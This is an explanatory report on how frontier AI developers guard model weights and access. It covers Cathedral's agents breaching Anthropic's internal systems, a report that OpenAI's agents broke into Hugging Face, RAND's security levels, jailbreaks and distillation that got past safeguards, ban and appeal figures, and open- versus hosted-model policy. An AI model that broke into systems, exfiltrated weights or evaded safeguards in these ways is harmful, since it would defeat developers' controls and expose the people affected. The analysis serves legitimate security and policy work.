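The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Staff use Slack to discuss Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic says the systems also held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says Cathedral didn't reach any source code, model weights, customer messages or Claude's answers.

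Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company says it shut off the access the same day. That is much faster than in the case where criminals used a victim's stolen key for three weeks. But a program can copy many messages in an afternoon, so even a same-day response may come after the theft.

The two companies disagree about how serious the incident was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the threat to national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it minimised its access to data. Each has a financial interest in its own version, because Cathedral sells security services and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

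Alex Stamos, who runs information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its third-party software better. There was no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws. Anthropic kept the affected services off until their makers confirmed the fixes.

OpenAI shares this exposure with Anthropic because it also relies heavily on Slack, as the newsletter writer thezvi notes in *AI #192*. Chat messages can contain a password, the name of the person who runs a server, or an engineer's explanation of a new training method. A thief could use the password or the name to plan another break-in, while the training method might be valuable in itself.

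### What employees can take with them

Some employees already have access to such information. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly involved with technology companies in China. The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains AI models, but the case didn't concern model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The conviction may deter others, but it can't undo anything people learned from the files.

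On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing says he also used an AI tool meant for staff to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. The case has not reached a verdict, but whatever the outcome, a dishonest employee could use such a tool to search a company's documents.

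*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) argues that know-how is harder to protect than weights. A company can keep weights on a limited number of guarded servers, but a better training method also appears in code, documentation and chat history, and the people who use it can give it away in conversation. Specialists who took part in the study thought that even attackers with few resources could get secrets from people. They had in mind both spies and employees who say too much at a conference.

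Know-how can save a rival a great deal of money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind that learned all the missing methods could build an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. It would still have to train the model, whereas someone who stole the weights could use them immediately.

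### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out what a company would have to do to prevent the theft of its model weights. It draws on interviews with 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government, and lists 38 attack routes in nine groups. Some are familiar, such as exploiting outdated software or using exposed passwords. Others include bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before delivery, an armed break-in, and distillation.

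Attackers have used the vast majority of these routes. The experts rated how likely each route was to work for five kinds of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Eight routes were probably beyond amateurs, criminals and ordinary insiders but possible for states. RAND then defined a security level (SL) for each kind of attacker. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

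| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, software updates, access records |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, tracking of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying harder, two independent layers of defence |
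| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights kept on an isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

Spending more to secure a company's main servers doesn't protect a second copy of the weights stored somewhere less secure, because a thief can take that copy instead. Mistral's customer had such a copy, and Mistral's own defences did nothing to protect it.

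The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on no more than a few dozen. The earlier calculation (3% for 30 people, 63% for 1,000) shows why the number matters, but RAND also suggests letting people work with a model without being able to copy it.

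Another dispute concerned limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The largest models take up terabytes, so a slow connection could make theft much harder. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in under half an hour over a connection of ten gigabits per second. At one megabyte per second, copying them would take 23 days, but the server could still send more than 200 answers of 750 words every second.

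Some experts thought such limits were extremely useful and had few drawbacks, while others thought they did not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use. The arithmetic partly supports both views. The limit gives the company more than three weeks to notice a thief using one server, but a thief who controlled 20 servers could finish in little more than a day. Limits protect know-how even less, because a valuable method may take up only a few lines of code.

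SL5 is difficult to combine with hosting because a provider has to keep working copies of the weights on machines reachable from the internet to answer customers. RAND concluded in 2024 that existing products and standard methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It thought SL5 would require new hardware, and probably help from national security agencies.

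### How well developers protect their weights

Companies seldom say which security level (SL) they have reached. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a group that wants to make SL5 possible, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and some were well below the rest. This was her own estimate, since no company had published one.

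Anthropic made a more limited claim in May 2025, when it put Claude Opus 4 under its own ASL-3 security standard. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders from stealing the model's weights, a level of protection close to SL3. It did not cover employees with special access to the systems that hold the weights, or a state that singled out Anthropic.

Evidence from 2026 is less direct. Five people familiar with OpenAI told The Indian Express that employees had warned its leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT's release. Anyone who could get into OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. The Indian Express also cites a person familiar with the matter who said that an executive had moved a quarter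 of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up that kind of information so that few people know all of it, with stricter divisions at each higher level. But the complaints about OpenAI mainly concern code and know-how, and they don't show who could copy the weights. Cathedral's success at Anthropic doesn't show this either, because a company can guard its weights much better than its salary records.

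The best-protected developers may have reached SL3 since Thiergart gave her estimate, but outsiders can't confirm it from what the companies publish. SL5 was still some way off when multipliercg wrote *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an undated newsletter that describes Thiergart's group as doing research and building prototypes. Most of the leading Chinese models that multipliercg knows of are open-weight, so their developers have no secret weights to protect.

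### Thefts that nobody reports

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of the weights of a leading hosted model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. The intruder at NovelAI did steal weights, but they were for a specialised image generator built on a public model.

This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. The people who posted LLaMA and Miqu wanted others to have them, but a government that stole Claude's weights would probably run them on its own computers and tell no one. Anthropic might not know about the theft, or might have reasons to keep quiet. National security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

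The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no such theft has occurred, unless most such thefts become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that one has occurred. If nine in ten became public, hearing of none would lower the estimate to about 2%. If only one in four did, the estimate would fall only to about 16%.

The known leaks involved a customer's employee, a contractor, the makers of business software and a company's own engineer, which is evidence of how many people a developer has to trust. The experts RAND consulted also agreed that insiders were a significant risk. A developer with more partners will usually have more places where a leak can occur, even if its own security is excellent.

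Yet most of these leaks did not release a leading model. How much control the developer lost depended largely on what its partner had received. Mistral had given its customer a file of model weights, which the customer's employee could share with anyone. The people who got into Mythos could use one of the strongest models in the world, but as far as public reports show, they never had its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

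## Do stricter access rules work, and what do they cost?

Providers have added four measures to their ordinary account rules. They restrict some models to a list of approved customers, which the people who got into Claude Mythos evaded. They also check identity documents, turn companies away because of who owns them, and give the public a heavily guarded version of a model and vetted customers a less guarded one.

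### Identity checks

Anthropic asks only some users for a photo ID and a selfie. *Identity verification on Claude* says the request may come when someone tries to use certain capabilities or during a routine check. Signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country can also trigger it. The ID must be a physical government document, so Anthropic doesn't accept scans, student cards or digital driving licences. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check.

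Anthropic's published enforcement figures don't show how many accounts it checks or how many fail, so the best evidence comes from people who sell ways around the check. A student who recruited Indonesians for this work told Cheng that a job ended if the face check failed, so the check stops some attempts. But seven months after Anthropic introduced the check, the Indonesian publication Siberaman counted 28 offers from 16 online sellers to help people pass it.

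The check also costs small buyers more per account than large ones. A broker told Cheng that relay operators order accounts in batches at a negotiated rate, while individuals pay more because they take up more of his time. The programmer in Shenzhen may therefore pay more for a false identity than a relay with hundreds of customers does.

Honest users lose some privacy when they verify their identity. Persona Identities, an outside company, collects and keeps their ID and selfie. Anthropic can view these records, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't copy the images. It promises not to train models on them or share them for marketing, though it may have to hand them over in response to a legal demand. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026), Persona also records the geometry of the user's face, which counts as biometric data.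 If someone stole this data, the user couldn't change it like a password.

### Ownership rules

Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 bars companies whose majority owners are in unsupported regions. Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies find it hard to refuse even when they operate elsewhere. A commentator in the Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called the rule the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that it could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions.

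The rule works against companies that are open about their owners. It did not keep out the companies that wanted Claude most, if Anthropic's later accusations against Alibaba, Moonshot and others are right. An ownership check is supposed to find customers like MiniMax's alleged shell company. A US House committee report lists Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and the leading Chinese universities Peking and Tsinghua among the customers served through relay tools, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

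Anthropic may have lost some useful information. When a Chinese company's subsidiary had an account in its own name, Anthropic knew whom to ask about suspicious requests. If the subsidiary moved to a relay, its requests would be mixed with those of people Anthropic can't identify. But Anthropic no longer openly supplies companies it considers a security risk, and companies that obey the rule have stopped using Claude.

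The rule also applies regardless of what a customer does. An engineer in Stockholm can lose access to Claude because a Chinese company owns 51% of her employer, while a competitor with a 49% Chinese owner may keep it. People in barred countries have no way to qualify at all. Macheng Shen, the AI researcher who paid for a Claude account he could never open, wanted to build a personal AI system and had already lost two accounts to bans. Anthropic can reasonably reply that it has no easy way to tell him apart from someone working for the army. That makes a ban easier to apply, but it still shuts him out.

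### Trusted access programmes

Under a trusted access programme, users get a risky ability only after the provider has approved them. In April 2026, ASIS International reported that Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview with about 40 organisations in the United States and Britain.

Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, although Chinese companies allegedly targeted its public models on a large scale. That is encouraging, but outsiders have had little opportunity to try because there are so few approved customers. The approval system also depends on everyone inside an approved organisation following the rules, and the contractor's employee who shared Mythos broke them.

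Such a programme can leave out people who need protection. ASIS International quotes The New York Times as reporting that many Chinese banks, energy companies and government agencies run the same software in which Mythos found weaknesses. They can't use Mythos to examine their own systems. If the software's makers release a fix, these organisations can install it too. But a bank outside the programme has to wait for the fix, and nobody in the programme will look for flaws in software that only that bank uses.

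For biology, Anthropic wants to judge applicants partly by their institution and to keep records of what they do. A scientist at a famous university can easily show an affiliation, but someone like Shen, who has a doctorate from MIT and works independently, may have no institution to vouch for him. A small laboratory may have only one person to do both the research and the paperwork.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

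Anthropic combines vetting with a public release. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of its strongest model, with extra safeguards for cyber and biological work, while approved customers can use Mythos 5. Similarly, the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group gets the full cyber abilities. Most people therefore get most of the model's abilities, which they wouldn't if only vetted customers could use it.

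Anthropic's September 2026 report describes only one case of misuse involving Fable or Mythos, which was distillation. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable was available for only about the last three months. Offenders who were satisfied with the older Opus models also had little reason to try Fable.

The extra safeguards also affect legitimate work. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic promised to tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request because of national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026). Without such a notice, a security researcher who gets a poor answer may conclude that the model can't do the work, when the provider has actually downgraded the request.

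### Deterrence or displacement?

Anthropic's strongest evidence that Fable's safeguards work is that Zhipu switched to other models. Zhipu had turned public records of software flaws into practice hacking problems, and wanted a strong model's solutions to train its own model. Fable's safeguards hampered the attempt. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees move to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". The other company's model solved the problems, and Opus mainly graded its answers.

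Fable's safeguards therefore protected Fable, but Zhipu still got help with hacking problems. This is displacement, where the offender continues the same work elsewhere, rather than deterrence, where the offender stops or does less of it.

The bird flu researcher's case looks better for Anthropic. Its classifiers led him to switch models too, but only to weak Claude models that the company considers incapable of expert-level biology. Anthropic can't see whether he also used a stronger model from another company. The classifiers also didn't hold back the scientist who wrote the orthopoxvirus grant application.

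A simple calculation shows why the two outcomes differ. Let *q* be the share of offenders who give up after a block, and *u* the usefulness of the substitute to those who switch, where 1 means as good as the blocked model and 0 means useless. If all of them had been getting the same amount of help, the total falls by this share:

reduction = q + (1 − q)(1 − u)

If 20% of the offenders give up and the others find a substitute that is 75% as useful, the reduction is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. If the substitute is 95% as useful, the reduction is 24%. In both cases the provider sees all the offenders disappear from the blocked model and might conclude that it stopped them all.

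A provider can lower *u* by putting the same safeguards on its older models or retiring them. Zhipu could use Opus 4.6 because Anthropic still sold it with weaker protection. But a provider can't do either to competitors' models, and FAR.AI found that some of those are far cheaper to jailbreak.

Telling deterrence from displacement requires evidence from beyond the blocked model. Other providers could check whether the same group had appeared on their systems. Investigators could also examine the group's work, because a group that has lost something valuable should finish later, spend more or produce something worse.

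There is some evidence that safeguards against distillation have slowed Chinese AI developers. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the matter who said increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason. The safeguards also slowed Moonshot, according to the report. If both companies could easily have got equally good data from another model, the safeguards shouldn't have delayed them.

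The sources are anonymous, and Zhipu had other problems. A new American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of chips abroad took effect on 19 November. It does not easily explain a delay to a model due that same month, although suppliers may have become cautious beforehand. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects the later training that refines a model, which matters for smaller updates. He said the chip rule affects the enormous first stage of training a flagship model.

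Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and claims that a new design lets it match models with three or four times as many parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). The delay may have hurt Zhipu less than it seems to have if this is true, but the safeguards may have had more effect if the claim is just marketing.

### Wrongful bans

Anthropic publishes figures on bans and appeals every six months. In the first half of 2026, it closed 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it closed in the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). The table also includes the figures Anthropic (2025) published for late 2024 and added for the next six months, and appeal figures for late 2025 that the campaign site No AI Lockout copied from Anthropic. The last column is calculated from the others.

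| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The number of overturned bans rose about 25-fold between the last two periods, much faster than the number of bans. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it tightened its rules, or it may have become better at correcting them. Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason, so the figures don't show whether identity checks, region rules or something else caused the increase.

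The number of mistaken bans is probably higher than the 42,000 that were overturned, because most banned users never appealed. It is almost certainly lower than 1.2 million, which is roughly the total if the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Innocent users are more likely to appeal than a relay operator who has lost 500 false accounts, and such accounts may make up a large share of the bans. An independent review of a random sample of bans, including those without an appeal, would narrow this wide range.

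Appealing a ban takes some effort. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, users must log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, and Anthropic doesn't promise a reply by any particular time. Banned users can still download their data. One listed ground for a ban is creating an account from an unsupported location, which could affect a Canadian who signed up during a trip to Shanghai.

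The appeal figures leave out much of the harm from region rules. If Liu appealed, Anthropic could correctly confirm that he had broken its rules, so the ban wouldn't count as a mistake. People who never sign up because they live in a barred country don't appear in the table.

### What governments have done

The American government has done more to control who rents powerful chips than who uses a hosted model. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report some of those who trained large AI models. The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later.

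That rule covered rented computing power, so Anthropic would not have learned from it who its users were. But it could have made relays easier to trace, since many run on rented servers, including hundreds in the United States. An operator would have had to identify himself to the hosting company, use someone else's identity or move the relay abroad.

The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A company that benefits from a suspicious customer's business could choose not to report that customer.

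The House passed a stronger bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Commerce Department doesn't treat renting out a chip over the internet as an export, and the act would let it require licences for such rentals (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). In late November, only the House had passed the bill, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

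The Commerce Department's November rule already covers some of the same activity. It requires licences for certain overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries. VOA reports that some existing suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders also agreed in December to add the AI Overwatch Act, which has its own provisions on remote access, to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

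On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent the memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). The administration promises to warn American AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, help the companies coordinate, and work with them to develop defences. It also promises to "explore" ways to hold offenders accountable, but the memorandum imposes no penalty.

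A bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the government would have 180 days to identify companies that extract abilities from American models and "fraudulent account network providers", which would include many relay operators. It would publish a list of attackers and consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts their purchases of American technology. The president could also freeze their assets but wouldn't have to. Just Security's author sees this discretion as an advantage, because the government can offer to withhold sanctions if a company changes its behaviour.

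The bill would also require the government to report how much distillation contributed to each company's models, something the public evidence doesn't show. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April 2026. The bill isn't among the three Eastland lists for the defence package, so it may need another route through Congress.

A third proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks and publish voluntary standards for preventing them. Its sponsors introduced it on 22 October, and it went to a House committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

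None of these measures has yet punished anyone for reselling model accounts. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reports that the Commerce Department added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, to the Entity List on 23 November, but that case concerns chips. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and plans to contest the decision. The House committee argues in its report that exporters, brokers and service providers will treat serious violations as a business cost as long as penalties stay manageable, and it calls for stronger civil and criminal penalties.

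Sanctions may work better against Alibaba than against the people who sell accounts, because Alibaba needs foreign chips and does business around the world. A broker who recruits villagers in Indonesia may have no American assets to freeze, and if he stops, someone else can replace him. Sanctions could also harm innocent companies. Just Security points out that American businesses have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and that cloud companies would have to screen their customers for links to a sanctioned developer.

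### What providers can tell each other

If Zhipu leaves Fable for a competitor's model, Anthropic needs that competitor's help to find out what Zhipu does next. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun exchanging information to detect distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Anthropic also told other AI companies how the dating-app studio had used their models.

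Competition law makes providers cautious about cooperating, because an agreement between rivals not to serve someone can be illegal. A Just Security article reports that uncertainty about what information they may share has limited cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum. The author thinks that sharing narrow security information would probably survive in court, where judges would weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. But each exchange would need its own legal analysis, and company lawyers tend to avoid risks.

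Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014, American competition authorities said that antitrust law shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks, and Congress passed an exemption the following year. The Law Reform Institute, the Just Security author's organisation, has asked for similar guidance on distillation. An exemption would have to be narrow, since companies allowed to discuss attackers could also be tempted to discuss prices or agree to exclude a customer building a rival product.

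Privacy also limits what providers can share with each other about banned users. Anthropic promises not to share identity documents with anyone except the companies that help it prevent fraud, unless the law requires it, so it can't send OpenAI a banned user's face scan. European law generally treats email addresses and many IP addresses as personal data too, so a provider needs a legal basis for sharing them. Fraud prevention can be a legal basis, but it doesn't justify sending a competitor every banned customer's conversations.

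Shared bans would also spread mistakes. If other providers had automatically copied Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026, at least 42,000 people or businesses could have lost access to several companies' models. Winning an appeal at Anthropic wouldn't necessarily restore the other accounts. If Anthropic instead shared the fixed instruction that Alibaba's software allegedly added to every request, OpenAI would have to find that instruction in its own traffic before it could ban anyone. Neither company would need to share customers' names.

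## Does hosting still control a model better than publishing its weights?

Zhipu gave up control over GLM-5.3 when it published the weights. Providers of hosted models still have control over theirs, but people often get around it. How much hosting still achieves depends partly on what those people could use instead and how soon they could get it.

### Two sides

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the chance to monitor the model for misuse, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. In AISI's tests of open-weight models, safeguards did little to stop the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but they easily got past these refusals.

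Anthropic's researchers reached a similar result for GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, which develops GLM-5.3. Skilled attackers have also got past the safeguards of hosted models.

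Sceptics can point to the relays, stolen keys and split tasks that defeat a hosted model's controls, and to the Mexican theft, where Anthropic banned the accounts only after an outside company reported its findings. Open weights also have advantages, as AISI acknowledges. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patients' data never reaches the developer and nobody else can change or withdraw the model.

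Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that openness also helps defenders. His company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Delangue says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

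### What a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring a release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do with hosted models or older tools such as web search. Knowing that criminals could use a model isn't enough to judge its release. A model's ability to write a convincing scam email, for example, proves little about its marginal risk, because a scammer could already copy one from the internet.

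Kapoor and colleagues' test for the risk an open model adds has six steps. An analyst names a specific threat, works out how much harm it already causes, and assesses how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model adds to the harm, asks how hard the extra harm would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that the research didn't yet establish how much risk open models added.

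The same test works for hosted models. Suppose 30 out of 100 would-be attackers could already succeed with existing tools, and that 50 could if a developer published a new model, but only 34 if the developer hosted it with good safeguards. Publishing would then add 20 successful attackers, and hosting would add four.

Now suppose evasion becomes so easy that 46 attackers succeed with the hosted model. Hosting then adds 16 successful attackers, and its advantage over publishing shrinks from 16 attackers to four. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, 50 attackers can succeed whatever the developer does, and neither hosting nor publishing adds any.

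Amazon's Ergo comes close to that last case. Amazon published the model's weights on 1 December 2026, four weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives Kimi a score of 337 on an index of general ability and Ergo 323. Ergo probably adds little risk, unless it is much cheaper to run or better at something harmful than its overall score suggests.

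The test's weakness is that each release raises the baseline for the next, so ten releases in a row could each add little risk but add a lot in total. Poorly guarded hosted models also raise the baseline. If attackers can easily jailbreak one company's hosted model, another developer can argue that publishing an equally capable model would make little difference.

### How many months hosting buys

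Sceptics also argue from substitutes. If an open-weight model of equal ability appears *T* months after a hosted one, hosting delays an attacker by at most *T* months. It doesn't delay those who evade the restrictions at once. If they make up a share *e* of all attackers, the average delay is at most

(1 − *e*) × *T*

With a lag of five months and 40% evading immediately, that is three months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. AISI tested hacking skills by giving models 70 short tasks and letting them attack simulated networks, including one that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's later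 estimate for Epoch, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, includes GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
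| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and long simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Ergo |

Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag rises from four months to six if catching up means having the higher estimated score. Epoch thinks its method may still understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best models.

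AISI's result covers only hacking, so it doesn't show how soon open-weight models will match hosted ones in biology. It also doesn't show whether they will match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview made in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

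The estimates disagree on whether the gap is closing. AISI's has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's has risen slightly from an average of three months. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and such trends seldom hold exactly.

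An attacker who has a model's weights also needs the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware notes that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended set-up needs at least 64 specialised processors. Models that fit on a single server or processor are further behind the best models. An attacker without that hardware could rent access to a large open-weight model from a company that runs it, but that company could notice him.

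But an attacker may not need the newest model. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but someone attacking thousands of poorly protected websites might prefer it.

A short lag doesn't show that hosting is useless, partly because hosting affects the lag. If the leading developers published their models, there would be no lag. If Chinese developers learn from Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, better protection against distillation should make the lag longer.

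Each new hosted model also restarts the delay before open-weight models catch up. If closed models can do tasks that take a person ten hours, Mozilla's figures imply that open ones can do tasks that take about 5.7 hours. An attacker who has only open-weight models gets better tools every few months, but defenders with access to the best hosted models still have better tools than the attacker.

### What defenders do with the time

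A delay of four to seven months helps if defenders use it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies for this reason. Fasano and colleagues say these companies found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software in the roughly five months before the arrival of GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks by itself.

But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. The security researcher Patrick Garrity estimated that as of September 2026, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found. The true figure may be higher, since some developers may have fixed flaws without announcing it. Even so, the estimate suggests that there are now too few people to check and repair software, and that a longer delay would help mainly by giving them more time.

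Publishing a security fix can also show attackers where the flaw is, so they don't have to discover it themselves. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet delivered them to users.

Defenders outside the trusted access programmes get no head start. Chinese banks that can't use Mythos can use GLM-5.3 to search their own systems, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too.

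### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The clearest advantage of hosting is that a provider can withdraw a model after releasing it. The American government tested this in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and on 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to end all access to both models by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter.

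Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shutdown the next day and called the order unprecedented. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, still worked, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. RANE (2026), a political risk analysis company, reported that the order came after Amazon told the administration about a jailbreak, which made the White House worry about China's access to the model. RANE says the jailbreak gave access to Mythos, but the two accounts may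 describe the same thing, since a jailbroken Fable would behave much like Mythos.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak added little risk. It said the demonstration it had reviewed showed a few minor flaws, all already known, that other public models could find without a jailbreak. If the government had no other evidence, suspending Fable prevented very little. But Anthropic may not have known everything the government knew, and it had an interest in making the jailbreak look harmless.

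The government lifted the order on 30 June, roughly 18 days after it began, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Some American organisations had started to regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Users had lost the models without warning, but Fable had been available for only three days, so few businesses could have depended on it. Withdrawing a model that a hospital had used for a year would do much more damage. The approved security teams lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, which used up part of their head start.

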